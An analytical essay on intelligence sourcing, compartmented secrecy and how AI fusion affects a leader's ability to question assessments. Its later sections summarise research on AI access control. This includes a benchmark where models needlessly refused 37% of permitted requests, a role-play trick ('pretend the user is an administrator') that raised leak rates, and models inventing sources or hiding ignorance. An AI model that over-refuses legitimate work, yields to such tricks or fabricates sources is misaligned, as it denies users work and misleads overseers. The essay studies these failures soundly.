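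On the other side, the House Intelligence Committee Democrats (2025) maintain that Putin clearly favoured Trump and that several bipartisan investigations reaffirmed this. The Daily Herald reported that two former CIA officials who led the work told The Washington Post they stood by their sourcing and analysis. On the public evidence, the CIA review's middle position seems the most reasonable, because the reviewers could read the original intelligence and reached a conclusion that did not fully suit the director who ordered the review.

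These critics and defenders all worked under constraints. The Republican staff spent about 1,400 hours on the assessment and its source reports, mostly in a CIA vault. They could check every citation, but they could not search for relevant reports that the assessment had left out, and the FBI refused to let them interview its working-level analysts. Those involved may also have legal reasons to be careful about what they say. In September 2026, Brennan's lawyer said that a Florida grand jury had subpoenaed Brennan in an investigation of former officials, according to ABC News' *Ex-CIA Director John Brennan issued subpoena in Trump "grand conspiracy" investigation* (2026).

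The reviewers also questioned whether such tight restrictions had been necessary, since more than 200 officials eventually received the most secret version of the assessment. The point is fair but not decisive, because a finished assessment can disguise details that a raw report reveals, and a source may be in more danger in July than in January. The people who restricted access in 2016 may have had the same worry as Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, who warned in his *Statement of Vice Chairman Warner on DNI Gabbard’s Release of Partisan HPSCI* (2025) that publishing the House report put some of the most sensitive American sources and methods at risk.

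### Compartments redistribute knowledge

A compartment determines who besides the leader can see a source, and therefore who can advise the leader about it. The sceptic overlooks this by considering only how much the leader can see. In September 2002 Blair knew more than Jones about where the report had come from, but Jones knew far more about what a chemical weapons programme looks like. Judging the report required both kinds of knowledge, and Jones could not advise Blair on it because he was not on MI6's distribution list.

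The same thing could happen with the missile launchers. Suppose the CIA's director takes the ministry official's report straight to the president, explains about the dinner and the brother-in-law, and allows only eight people to read it. An analyst who has followed the hostile army for ten years knows that the brother-in-law's section of the general staff never sees movement orders, but she is not one of the eight. The president now knows exactly how the official heard the story, which even the full written assessment would not have revealed, but nobody in the room can explain that the brother-in-law was probably guessing.

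This weakens the first premise, because secrecy rules do not always keep information about sources from the most senior readers, and sometimes let them see more of it than the experts do. It also qualifies the second, because Blair got past the usual limits quite easily when his adviser asked for a briefing and the head of MI6 was keen to give one.

A sceptic could reasonably conclude from these cases that leaders may lose little when they are not told about sources, since Blair heard about the source and was still misled. It does not follow that leaders lose little when the experts cannot see the sources, and the British case suggests that this can be harmful.

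### How common such cases are

Both cases may also have been unusual, and the participants mostly thought they were. Dearlove told the Iraq Inquiry that it would have been "very rare" for him to discuss MI6's sources with ministers, which supports the sceptic's view of normal practice. French said that intelligence on limited distribution was regularly shared with experts later, so that they could draft with a common understanding. If he was right, it was uncommon to leave out the relevant experts, even though restricted reports were common. The CIA reviewers likewise called the exclusion of two agencies in 2016 a significant deviation from typical practice, and warned against inferring wider problems from one judgment.

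Nobody outside the agencies can check these impressions. ODNI has acknowledged special channels for named readers, but there seems to be no public count of the reports that pass through them, or of how often a leader reads one that no suitable specialist has seen. We know about these two cases because public controversies led to inquiries. A misleading report that caused no scandal would probably have stayed secret, as would a restricted report that turned out to be accurate, so the public record can't show how often such cases happen.

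Even if leaders rarely see sources that analysts cannot, these cases are unlikely to be spread evenly across subjects. Agencies restrict reports most tightly when a source is especially valuable, and such a source is likely to be reporting on something a leader badly wants to know. The Butler Review treated the risk as wider than one bad report. It recommended, in a passage reproduced in the Iraq Inquiry's *Iraq WMD assessments, July to September 2002*, that agencies should always seek ways to show technical reports to the best available experts, even when the source needs protection. Before the 2024 election, the CIA similarly gave designated analysts across the agencies consistent access to the most restricted intelligence on election interference.

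## Questioning an assessment without seeing its sources

In September 2002 Tony Blair knew more than Britain's weapons specialists did about where MI6's new report had come from, but this doesn't seem to have made him doubt it. That is a problem for the sceptic's fourth premise, that a leader's power to question an assessment depends on seeing its sources. The argument fails if leaders can test an assessment's claims in some other way.

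Alvin Goldman's *Experts* (2001), a philosophy paper on how laypeople should decide which specialists to trust, gives an example of another way to question a claim. A driver rests in a parked car, eyes closed, while someone nearby describes the make and colour of each passing car. The driver has some reason to believe the descriptions. Then the driver looks up and finds that the speaker is wearing a blindfold and isn't facing the road. The driver no longer has that reason, despite not having checked a single car. Hearing about the blindfold from a passenger would have had the same effect.

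### Six questions about the launchers

Suppose the president reads that the hostile army is probably preparing to move missile launchers north. There are six questions worth asking.

| Question | Answer in the invented case | What the person answering must know |
|---|---|---|
| How many independent sources are there? | One official, one intercepted call and some photographs | Whether separate reports come from the same person |
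| How do they know? | The official heard it from a relative on the general staff | How the story reached him |
| What do they stand to gain? | He wants an American visa for his daughter | His dealings with the CIA |
| What is missing? | Any report from the missile units | What the agencies looked for and didn't find |
| Who disagrees? | A DIA analyst who expects a routine exercise | What other analysts think |
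| What would change the judgment? | Photographs of the wagons leaving empty | What such a move normally looks like |

None of the answers contains a name. An analyst who has read the file can answer the last three questions without knowing anything about the official beyond his source description. The WMD Commission wanted President Bush to press for answers like these. It wanted analysts to explain how much they didn't know, and collection agencies to explain why they had nothing better on key topics. It also wanted the agencies to say which alternatives might be true.

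Only someone who knows more about the source than the page shows can answer the other three questions. Somebody has to compare the two identities to tell whether a second report comes from the same man, and somebody has to have asked him how he knows what he reported. But the president needs only the answers, for example that the man is repeating a relative's story and wants something from the Americans.

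Knowing a source's name would sometimes help a president. If the source were the hostile country's finance minister, a president who had negotiated with him might know that he exaggerates. Reading the raw report can also reveal a problem nobody has mentioned, such as the clause about Putin in 2016 that five people interpreted in five ways. This is the best argument for the fourth premise, because a leader who has only other people's answers can't easily catch what they missed. Powell's questions failed for this reason when the people answering were sure of themselves.

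Thinking of the right question also takes some knowledge. According to *Fixing the Facts or Missing the Mark?* (2011), from the American foreign policy institute FPRI, one benefit of healthy relations between intelligence officials and policymakers is that the officials can suggest questions the policymakers ought to ask. A document can suggest such questions only if its writer foresaw the need for them.

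### What answering for the sources means

*Answering for the sources* means being able to say, when asked, what a judgment rests on, how good that basis is and what is missing. For the launchers, a full answer would take about 15 seconds. The judgment rests mostly on one man, and there is nothing from the missile units. He heard the story second-hand and wants a visa, though three of his four earlier reports were right.

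A person can give this answer and still be wrong about the launchers. Goldman distinguishes a field's primary questions, such as whether the launchers will move, from secondary questions about what the evidence is and what other specialists make of it. Answering questions about the sources requires knowledge of the secondary kind. An analyst who wrongly expects the launchers to move can still describe the evidence accurately, and a president who hears her description may reach a better judgment than hers.

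Explaining the reasoning behind an assessment is different from identifying its sources, though the two are easily confused. An analyst might explain that launchers this heavy travel by rail, that armies stock up a garrison before they reinforce it, and that both signs are present. Every step could be sound even if she had no idea that the tip came from a dinner conversation.

Vouching for a conclusion substitutes reputation for evidence. In 2016, a superior did this by telling an ODNI analyst, "you need to trust me on this." It may be reasonable to trust someone with a good record, but that leaves the listener with nothing more to ask about.

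It isn't enough either that someone will be held responsible for a mistake. A president can dismiss the CIA's director if the launchers never move, which gives the director a good reason to find out beforehand what the judgment rests on. But a director who hasn't done so can't answer the question. No president would dismiss the officer who meets the ministry official, although she could answer it better than anyone.

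### Three hard cases

Analysts often lack the details that matter most. The page about the launchers refers to "indirect access" because that is all its author knows. If the president asks how the official heard the story, she can say that she doesn't know, that the answer matters because the judgment depends mainly on him, and that the officer who meets him can find out. Her reply is incomplete, but the president then knows whom to ask. If she called him "well placed", she would be vouching for a man she knows almost nothing about. The British specialists of 2002 were worse off, since they could have told a minister only that someone else had seen a report.

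An analyst with every clearance he needs may still struggle to say what is missing from an assessment, because he may not have read the underlying reports. One Iraq analyst told the WMD Commission that the demand for short daily items had become so acute that he stopped reading his own in-box of intelligence reports. Instead, a junior analyst with no expertise in Iraqi weapons picked out whatever looked interesting. The commission called the example unusually dramatic.

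A briefer who has read only the written assessment can take the president's questions back to the agency. The president can then still do much of the questioning, provided that someone there can answer for the sources and the decision can wait. The drawback is mainly that follow-up questions take longer. With the analyst in the room, a president could ask how the official knows, hear about the relative, ask what the relative does at the general staff, and reach the weak point in two minutes. Through a briefer who comes once a day, the same exchange might take days. Caveats can also weaken as people pass them along, as the doubts about Curveball did.

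What the briefer can discuss affects which subjects come up. According to the WMD Commission, the agencies typically kept technical assessments out of the president's daily book because they thought such assessments were too cumbersome for it and harder for non-technical briefers to discuss with the president. Some of these assessments reached senior policymakers separately.

The hardest case is a leader who gets a true answer but can't judge it. Suppose the analyst tells the president that the quartermaster ordered 9,000 ration packs, 40 per cent more than is usual for the season. The president has no idea whether a 40 per cent increase is a lot. Neither the transcript of the call nor the quartermaster's name would help.

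Goldman calls a statement esoteric if it belongs to the expert's field and a layperson can't check it, and exoteric if a layperson can. The claim that 9,000 ration packs point to reinforcements is esoteric. But anyone who has heard gossip can understand that the official is repeating what a relative said, and can see why it matters. The six questions are useful to a president largely because many of the answers are like this. Raw reports are often full of esoteric statements, so seeing them may add less to a leader's power to question an assessment than the sceptic assumes.

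*AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024), a British study, examined how to communicate trust and uncertainty to senior readers of intelligence produced with AI's help. It recommended a layered approach, as summarised by the trade association techUK (2024). The finished product should always make sense to a non-technical reader, and readers with technical expertise should be able to request more detail on how well the system performs and where it falls short. A minister without that expertise can use the extra detail only with the help of an adviser who understands it.

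### Intelligence as delegation

If a president can't judge ration orders, it makes sense to leave judging them to someone who can. Martin, the CIA analyst quoted earlier on delegation, sees this as the nature of intelligence, because an agency can process information in ways that leaders can't. On this view, a president who asked for the transcript would be taking back work they had good reason to delegate.

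*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a 2024 philosophy paper, supports this with a different argument. When experts conflict, laypeople can try to settle the question themselves or try to judge which expert is reliable. The paper calls the first approach extremely unpromising because training gives experts a significant edge.

People who delegate a task usually keep the right to ask how it went. The political scientist Richard Betts, quoted by FPRI, compares the agencies to a library. They keep track of all sources, secret or not, and bring them together in coherent form when policymakers who aren't experts ask. A reader who hasn't searched the shelves still expects the librarian to know what is on them. Pfaff (2026), in *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, an article in the CIA's journal, counts assessing confidence and surfacing dissent as part of the analyst's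 sense-making. A president who delegates that work therefore also relies on the analyst to know who disagrees and how firm the judgment is.

Delegation still leaves the problem of telling whether the person doing the work is any good. The philosopher John Hardwig argued that a layperson's reliance on an expert is necessarily blind, since the layperson lacks the expert's reasons. Goldman replies that a layperson who lacks those reasons may still have other reasons to think the expert's are good. If he is right, the fourth premise is too strong, because people can have grounds for trusting or doubting a judgment without seeing the evidence behind it.

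### How a layperson can judge an expert

Goldman considers five kinds of evidence that a layperson might use to choose between two experts: their arguments, how many other experts agree with each, their credentials, their interests and their past record. He doesn't claim the list is complete. A president who has never seen a raw report can use all five, though some are much weaker than others.

A listener who can't follow an argument may still notice that one expert rebuts every point while the other rebuts none. Goldman thinks this is a reasonable sign of greater expertise, but he warns against relying on quick, smooth replies, because a well-coached witness can give them too. The analyst who won the argument at the December 2002 meeting about Curveball had an answer to the doubts but was wrong.

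Agreement between experts is weaker evidence than it appears if one is following the other. Suppose the CIA concludes that the launchers will move and the DIA agrees. As with the reports on Iraq, the value of that agreement depends on how much likelier the DIA is to agree if the CIA is right than if it is wrong. If the DIA goes along with the CIA 80 per cent of the time in both situations, its agreement adds nothing. If DIA analysts check the reports for themselves, and agree 80 per cent of the time when the CIA is right but only 40 per cent when it is wrong, their agreement doubles the odds that the CIA is right. A president who thought the move 50 per cent likely after hearing from the CIA should then think it 67 per cent likely.

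This problem is broader than several reports relying on one source, because the DIA can disagree with the CIA fairly often and still add nothing. Goldman calls such an expert a "non-discriminating reflector". A president can look for one by asking the DIA's analyst whether she examined the evidence herself or adopted the CIA's view. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, objects that the principle behind Goldman's argument is not generally true and that Goldman's formal proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. But Coady agrees that simply counting experts is often a bad idea, so the president's question would still be worth asking.

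Credentials probably help a president least, since nearly everyone who briefs presidents has impressive ones. Interests are easier to learn about and can matter a great deal. A 1999 study cited by Goldman found that 38 per cent of non-profit-funded studies of new cancer drugs reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5 per cent of those funded by drug companies. The ministry official wants a visa, and the agency that recruited him wants its source to be valuable. A bias that a whole profession shares is harder for an outsider to detect, because the other experts who might point it out have it too.

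Goldman thinks an expert's past record may be the best evidence. Hardly anyone alive in 2001 could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to tell. A layperson can therefore find out afterwards who was right without knowing any astronomy. The method suits the question of whether the launchers will move by next month, because the answer will be clear by then. It is less useful for judgments about what a foreign ruler wants, which may stay uncertain for decades. It also requires somebody to keep the record. Goldman notes that a juror has no chance to look up how often an expert witness has been right, and a president with ten minutes for the daily book has little more chance to check an analyst's record.

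His conclusion is "decidedly mixed". He ends by asking what sort of intermediaries could help laypeople trust experts less blindly. A good briefer could fill that role, as could an analyst who can answer for the sources.

### What senior consumers seem to want

Some accounts suggest that leaders want someone they can question. Gates and Bolten, both quoted earlier, wanted to know what evidence supported a judgment, and neither asked for a source's name. One lesson in the Center for the National Interest's *Intelligence Studies*, apparently from an interview with Zalmay Khalilzad, a former American ambassador to Afghanistan and Iraq, is that a policymaker needs above all to be able to call a trusted expert securely at any hour. The expert should have spent a lifetime on the subject and know it first-hand. Laurence Silberman, co-chairman of the WMD Commission, urged the administration to press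 the agencies harder, even at the risk of seeming to inject politics, according to The Washington Times (2005).

According to NSDPI's *Expert Panel Scrutinizes the Tradecraft Implications of AI* (2026), Rebecca Hersman, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, told a conference panel that she doubted whether many policymakers understood or cared about tradecraft, the working methods of intelligence. She added that many leaders have been sceptical since the failure over Iraq. Leaders frustrated by opaque sources and methods, she said, may turn to their own AI chatbots as trusted advisers.

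Her two remarks are consistent, since a president may have no interest in the rules for endnotes and still be annoyed that nobody will say how the agencies know something. She was giving an impression, and the conference report cites no survey. If she is right about chatbots, leaders would be turning to a tool that can respond to any question at once but normally has no access to the secret reports. A chatbot could explain how armies move launchers and perhaps suggest some of the six questions, but it would have no information about the brother-in-law. Hersman also warned that AI systems, in trying to be helpful, are reluctant to reveal that they don't know an answer, which is a serious fault when a president might ask them what is missing.

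There is some evidence that confident forecasts make people less inclined to consult an expert. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Why human expertise still matters in the age of AI certainty* describes a study of experts who presented technology-based pictures of the future directly to laypeople. These pictures made the future look so certain that audiences no longer saw a need for expert guidance. Experts who used the same tools more selectively and preserved some of the uncertainty kept their role.

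### Whether secrecy makes people ask less

Labeling information secret may have a similar effect. In *The Secrecy Heuristic*, Travers, Van Boven and Judd (2014) tested in three experiments whether people treat information as better because it is secret. In the first, people gave more weight to secret information than to public information when making recommendations about foreign political candidates.

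The second experiment used two real policy papers from 1995 about whether the United States should stop a sale of fighter jets from Belarus to Peru. The State Department's paper supported intervention and the National Security Council's opposed it, according to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. The researchers told some participants, chosen at random, that the State Department's paper had been classified and the Council's had always been public. They told the others the reverse. *Do Intel Analysts Believe Info Is Good Just Because It's Secret?* (Richey, 2013) reports that, on a scale from 1 to 11, participants rated the quality of the supposedly secret paper 7.46 on average and the supposedly public one 6.93. Because the labels were random, the contents of the papers can't explain the gap.

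In the third study, the researchers used a 1978 National Security Council memo about selling fighter jets to Taiwan. Everyone read the same memo, but some believed it had been secret. In The New York Times' *Do You Wanna Know a Secret?*, the researchers write that these readers found it more useful, important and accurate than the others did, and thought the council's decisions based on it were wiser.

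The gap in the second experiment is only about half a point, and the participants do not appear to have been ministers or intelligence officers. They also may not have made a mistake. A commenter on Richey's article, signing as Dick Heuer, the name of a former CIA officer known for his work on analysts' biases, objected that preferring secret information is an error only if the secret information is less likely to be accurate. The objection is fair, since a stolen war plan may well be better evidence than a newspaper. But the experiments show that the label can raise people's opinion of a document even when the contents are the same, and a leader who accepts the label in place of an account of the source has less reason to ask for one.

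The people who answer a leader's questions may also prefer classified information. National Intelligence University (2023) says American intelligence strongly prefers it to public sources, and that this sometimes makes assessments less accurate. In 2005, the WMD Commission found that analysts who routinely received secret reports too often regarded unclassified ones as less important. If the president asked what would change the judgment about the launchers, such an analyst might forget to mention that the hostile country's railway publishes its freight timetable.

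Seeing more secret material does not necessarily make a leader a better questioner. A president who reads the official's raw report may notice a weakness that the analyst missed, but may also be too impressed by a real secret to ask the obvious questions.

### What is left of the fourth premise

The fourth premise is mostly wrong about leaders. A president can ask all six questions about the launchers, and understand most of the answers, without seeing a raw report or learning a source's name. Seeing the sources does help a leader check the person answering, and the Curveball case shows that this can matter. But few leaders have the time or training to do this well, and Blair's extra knowledge was no substitute for a specialist's.

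The premise is much closer to the truth when applied to someone other than the leader. Someone must have seen the official's report to say that he is the main source, and someone must have talked to him to say how he knows. If the president can't reach anyone who has done either, the answers will be only guesses or assurances. A leader's power to question an assessment therefore depends on reaching people who know its sources, directly or through a briefer. The sceptic's first three premises concern what a leader can see, so even if they are all true, they do not show that a leader who loses access to those people has lost little.

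## Whether AI fusion hides more than the rules already do

A president who can't see the sources can still question an assessment by asking an analyst who has seen them. The sceptic's third premise is that AI fusion hides no more of the sourcing than the rules already do. That could be true for presidents, who see little of the sourcing anyway, but false for the analysts they would ask.

### Opaque analysts and opaque machines

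The sceptic can start with the analyst who wrote that the army is "probably" preparing to move its launchers. If someone asks why she didn't write "almost certainly", she will give a sensible reason, but she can't be sure it was the real one. Perhaps she was cautious because of a report she read last spring and has since forgotten. People often explain their own judgments badly, and an endnote can't convey everything she learned from watching one army for ten years. The president received only a single page, which left out her reasoning.

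An AI system can write the same page, and software can attach the same sourcing to it: a citation for each report, the source description copied from that report, and a short summary of how good the evidence is. The agencies' standards seem to apply to the document whether a person or an AI wrote it. The Belfer Center's *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (2024) traces those standards to a 2004 law that Congress passed after the failed estimate on Iraq. The law requires ODNI to assign someone to ensure that finished intelligence products are timely, objective and independent of political considerations.

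An AI system may be easier to examine than an analyst in one respect, because it can write the page again roughly as if it had never seen the ministry official's report, while the analyst can't forget what she has read. Suppose the system writes the paragraph 20 times with his report and 20 times without it. If 18 of the drafts with the report contain the word "probably" and only 3 of the others do, the judgment depends heavily on him. The human-written page didn't show how much the judgment depended on him, and the analyst herself could only have estimated it.

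The repeated runs are necessary because language models are less consistent than this argument might suggest. The intelligence staff of an American Air Force wing point out in Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards* that identical inputs can produce different outputs, and that a model may invent its sources. They write that nobody would trust a human analyst who behaved that way. Ordinary software can catch invented sources by checking that every cited report exists, but it has more trouble detecting when a real report doesn't support the sentence citing it.

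How opaque an AI system is also depends on what it does. An essay on training analysts, *All-Source Intelligence Analysts as Confident Consumers of AI-Enabled Outputs* (2026), distinguishes AI-facilitated outputs, which speed up work that analysts could do themselves, from AI-generated ones, which come from patterns that analysts might never find. A translation of the quartermaster's call is AI-facilitated, and any linguist can check it against the recording. But a system might also study two years of rail traffic, ration orders and radio signals, and report that their present combination usually precedes a move north. No analyst could repeat that work by hand, and the essay warns that such results are difficult and sometimes impossible to interpret. It also notes that much intelligence concerns events with few or no precedents, for which patterns in old data may be a poor guide.

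So the sceptic is right that human reasoning is opaque too, but an analyst who can't fully explain her reasoning can usually still say what she read. She can tell a president that she saw one report from an official and nothing from the missile units, and the president can use that answer. With AI fusion, whether anyone can give such an answer depends on who is allowed to see what went into the system.

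### Software as a reader

Suppose the official's report, the quartermaster's call and the satellite photographs belong to three different compartments. A deputy Treasury secretary planning sanctions against the army's suppliers is cleared only for the photographs. She asks an AI system whether the launchers are about to move.

The system needs its own permission to open the reports. ODNI's *ORCON Need to Know Access*, a technical specification for the computer systems that guard originator-controlled material, covers "Persons or NPEs" (non-person entities, which include software). Like a person, an NPE must get the originator's permission before it opens or distributes the material. Guard software compares the tags on a report with the attributes of the person or NPE requesting it, then grants or refuses access. ODNI wanted these decisions to be uniform across the agencies because local offices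 had been interpreting the agreements differently. ODNI's companion specification for security markings ties an NPE's access to its accreditation, the formal approval it has received.

So the CIA could let the Treasury's analysts read the official's report but bar the Treasury's AI system from reading it. But permission to open three reports doesn't determine who may read a sentence based on all three. The ORCON rules limit an assessment's readers to people authorised to read every marked report it uses. An agency can build its system to apply that limit in at least three ways.

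### A system that reads only what its user may see

Under the most cautious design, the system opens only the photographs for the deputy secretary. It reports that empty rail wagons have gathered near the launchers' base, and that this could mean either a move or an exercise. She may open everything the system used, so she can check the answer herself. Any imagery analyst can check it too. The design hides nothing from her beyond what the rules already hid.

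*Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) argues for this approach in companies. It proposes that software apply access lists by fixed rules for everyone in the conversation, both when a model learns from documents and when it looks them up. If the deputy secretary asked her question together with a colleague cleared only for intercepted calls, the system could use neither the photographs nor the call.

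This protection leaves her with a worse answer. The president reads that the army is probably moving its launchers, while she reads that it may be holding an exercise. ODNI requires people who write a less classified version of an assessment to keep the same judgment, but a system given only the photographs cannot do this.

A model trained on secret reports may repeat what they say to anyone, even if the documents it can look up are controlled. Some researchers therefore keep knowledge from restricted data in separate parts of the model. *FlexOlmo* (2025) describes a language model built from modules that different owners train on their own closed data. Its operators can include or leave out a module each time they use the model, with no further training. Adding such modules to a module trained on public data improved performance by 41 per cent on average. The modules are similar to compartments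 that software can open or close for each reader.

*Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026) gives each level of access its own small add-on to a shared model. A key opens one add-on per request, and administrators can audit each use. That would keep the official's report away from the deputy secretary. But with only one add-on open per request, the system could not combine knowledge held in two of them, which is the purpose of fusion. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) raises the more practical problem that methods of this kind cope poorly when permissions change. Permissions in an intelligence agency change whenever someone joins or leaves a compartment.

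It also matters whether ordinary software enforces the limits or the model has to decide for itself. *SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested ten leading models on 135 pairs of tasks in an invented consulting firm. In one pair, the user asks the model to carry out the instructions in a memo, which include emailing a client's contact list to someone. The two versions differ only in a label that identifies the memo's author as a verified colleague or an unverified outsider. A model passes only if it sends the list when the memo is from the colleague and refuses when it is from the outsider, so a model that always obeys or always refuses scores zero.

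Without labels or a list of the user's permissions, the models could not distinguish the two versions in each pair, and passed 5.8 per cent of pairs only through random variation. With both, they passed 49 per cent. The researchers calculated that a perfect outside check that blocked every forbidden action would raise this only to 63 per cent, because the models also failed 37 per cent of the requests they should have carried out. Where a model gave a reason, the most common reason was that the material was sensitive.

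Siu and colleagues conclude that the checks belong in the software around the model. The tests took place in April and May 2026, so newer models may do better, and most of the tests involved actions like sending email rather than writing assessments. The needless refusals are still worrying because everything in a compartment is sensitive. If a system silently skipped a report it was allowed to use, neither the deputy secretary nor the president would be able to see the gap.

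### A system that reads everything and restricts its output

The agency could instead let the system read all three compartments and show the result only to people cleared for all of them. This fits the ORCON rule for assessments. The president gets the full judgment with its sources, the deputy secretary gets nothing, and anyone else cleared for all three can check the work.

If an AI system draws on three restricted reports, there might be a dozen people authorised to read them all. That number could fall quickly as the system reads more. Suppose a senior analyst has a 90 per cent chance of being authorised to read any one restricted report, independently of the others. Her chance of being authorised to read all of them is 73 per cent with 3 reports, 12 per cent with 20, and about 1 in 38,000 with 100. Real lists of authorised readers overlap a great deal, so the number would fall more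 slowly in practice. But even in 1977 the CIA's own researchers had trouble finding anyone cleared for every compartment, and an AI system may draw on several hundred reports at once. The president, who will not read several hundred reports to check one paragraph, could end up as the only person entitled to see every input.

I think this is the most serious problem with the third premise.

When an analyst combines reports by hand, she has usually read them all, though some analysts skim and large assessments have several writers. Software can combine reports that no one person has read. An agency could still make sure someone reads them all by clearing a few analysts for everything its system reads, but it would have to choose to do this against the instincts of the offices that guard compartments.

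### A system that reads everything and releases a stripped version

The design most useful to the deputy secretary is also the hardest to make safe. The system reads all three compartments and tells her that the army is probably preparing to move its launchers this month, without saying how anyone knows. She gets the same judgment as the president, but can check only that it doesn't contradict her photographs. Someone cleared for all three compartments has to confirm that the sentence matches the reports and reveals nothing about their sources.

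Removing the names may not be enough. The deputy secretary knows that photographs of empty wagons can't show when the launchers will leave, so she can infer from the words "this month" that the agencies have another source. If she also learns from a separate item that the general staff chose the date at a small meeting, she can guess roughly where that source is, even though each item was harmless by itself. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) describes AI agents that draw private conclusions from several innocent results, and compares this to what intelligence officers call the mosaic effect, in which unclassified pieces together reveal a secret.

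Tallam (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, shows why ordinary permissions don't solve the problem. In one example, two AI agents retrieve data from different collections, and a third combines the results for a user. Even if both retrievals were allowed, someone still has to decide whether the third agent may see both results, whether the user may see them combined, and whether the combination reveals something that neither collection does alone. Tallam argues that no single technique answers all of these questions.

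*The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) tested two defences. Having each agent reason about what a questioner might be trying to work out reduced leaks but made the agents noticeably worse at legitimate tasks. Letting the agents confer before answering gave a better balance. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), which covers systems that look up documents before they answer, finds that protective controls commonly cause some loss of usefulness, speed or search quality.

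Other researchers try to control what a model writes after it has read everything. *Chain-of-Authorization*, from March 2026, has the model reason about the user's permissions before it answers. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Permit*, adjust the model's internal activity instead. They gave models the same question and documents with and without a statement of the user's permissions, and measured how the activity changed. Most of the change lay in a few dimensions, and in one model 13 of 3,584 accounted for 80 per cent of it. Their method learns a small adjustment for each permission level and applies it while the model writes.

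They tested it on hospital records, with four kinds of staff and four permission levels for each. The table shows how often an answer disclosed something the user was not allowed to know.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No permission rules | 96.8% | 97.0% |
| Rules in the instructions | 9.0% | 42.2% |
| Adjusted internal activity (best version) | 0.0% | 2.5% |

The improvement is large, and the answers stayed about as useful as before. But at 2.5 per cent, an agency that released 400 stripped items would expect about ten leaks. When the researchers tried to trick the Llama model, for example by telling it to pretend that the user was an administrator, its leak rate rose from zero to 1 per cent. Sun and colleagues offer no formal guarantee, and recommend using the method in addition to existing access controls. Checking an answer for a patient's telephone number is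 also easier than judging whether "this month" points to a meeting of the general staff.

If nobody is cleared to compare the stripped version with the originals, a second AI system might do it. In *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025) tested a similar setup on databases, with one model writing a query and another checking it against the user's permissions. The researchers scored refusals on a scale where 1 means the system refused every forbidden request and no permitted one. On one collection of databases, four models scored between 0.60 and 0.83 when they did both jobs in one step, and about 0.87 to 0.88 with a separate checker.

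On a harder collection, the checker's score fell from 0.90 with short permission rules to 0.69 with long ones, and intelligence agencies' rules are very long. The models were fairly small and are now old. The more lasting difficulty is that the researchers always knew the right answer, because a program can work out exactly which columns a database query touches. No such test exists for a paragraph about launchers, and Klisura and colleagues caution that their findings may not carry over to summaries and reports.

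| Design | What the deputy secretary learns | Who can check the result | Is anyone cleared for every input? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads only what its user may see | Wagons have gathered, perhaps for an exercise | She and any imagery analyst | Yes, including her |
| Reads everything, restricts output | Nothing | The few people in all three compartments | A few people, and perhaps only the president if there are many inputs |
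| Reads everything, releases a stripped version | The launchers will probably move this month | The same few, but not her | The same few |

The third premise holds for the cautious design. For the other two designs, it holds only if the agency keeps some analysts cleared to see everything the system reads. Otherwise, AI fusion hides sources from the people who used to combine them, which the secrecy rules did not do.

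### What fusion can conceal

Critics also object that, even for a reader cleared to see everything, a fused sentence may match no single report. Suppose the system writes that the launchers will reach the northern garrison by 20 March. None of the three reports it cites contains that date, which the system worked out from the size of the ration order and the usual speed of military trains.

Human analysts write such sentences all the time, and under the existing standards they should label a judgment as a judgment and cite what it depends on. A system can do the same when it has used three reports. A list of 300 citations would be nearly useless, and ODNI's sourcing directive tells agencies to avoid "exhaustive source listings". An article in The Cipher Brief on reforming analytic standards argues that the current ones suit a world of scarce secrets and long written reports. It notes that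 in 2023 the agency that handles American satellite imagery was taking in 70,000 new data points a second. Nobody can footnote each of those, so the optional summary of which evidence mattered most becomes more important as fusion grows.

AI fusion may also make a hidden common source harder to notice. In the earlier example, the brother-in-law told his story to both the ministry official and a trader working with an allied service. The system finds two reports with different wording and source descriptions, and may treat them as independent. This can make a weak claim look strong, as it did with Iraq. Rewriting the paragraph without the official's report won't expose the mistake, because the trader's report will still support the same conclusion. AI can also add copies. If one system summarises the official's report and another later treats the summary as a new report, a single dinner conversation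 will have produced three items.

The sceptic can reply that human analysts missed common sources for years, often because they could not see who the sources were. Software that could read the collectors' files might compare thousands of sources and find that two have the same relative. This could be an advantage of AI fusion, but the software would need access to the identities that agencies protect most strictly, and the people checking its work would need to know at least that two reports shared a source.

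The last objection is that one system's error can reach many products. Suppose ten analysts each translate the quartermaster's call for their own assessments, and each has a 5 per cent chance of mistaking "rations" for "rockets". The ten assessments will contain half an error on average, and anyone who makes the mistake will almost certainly have colleagues who disagree. If one system with the same error rate translates the call for all ten, the average is the same, but there is a 5 per cent chance that all ten assessments are wrong in the same way, with no disagreement to reveal the mistake. Even a single flawed product can be dangerous, as when American forces nearly boarded a Chinese ship.

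Ten real analysts would not be fully independent either, since they share training, colleagues and sometimes a faulty source. The operators of a shared system can also correct it once for everyone. If the system records which reports went into which paragraphs, they can find every product that used a report its originator has withdrawn. In 2002 the Pentagon's analysts had to remember a separate notice to know that the Iraqi major was a fabricator. Tallam counts the handling of withdrawn data among the unsolved problems of AI agents, asking what should happen to results when someone revokes access to the data halfway through a task.

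### The 2024 citation standard

American agencies already have a rule for citing AI, ICS 206-01, which ODNI issued on 2 December 2024. The standard covers how to cite publicly available information, commercially available information and the intelligence that analysts draw from them. According to Federal News Network, it replaced a 2017 version that was not public. MeriTalk reports that it applies to products that combine several kinds of intelligence as well as those based entirely on open sources, so an analyst who uses a newspaper in a secret assessment has to follow it.

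According to Pangea Research, which gives the fullest public account, the standard treats AI tools much like sources. Analysts must give enough detail for a reader to judge what a tool contributed and how far to trust it. For a program that identifies objects in photographs, this could include its training data, its accuracy and the level of confidence the analyst required. For a language model, the version and the prompt matter, since changing either can change the answer. When a data company resells other people's information, the citation should name the original owner and describe any changes the company made.

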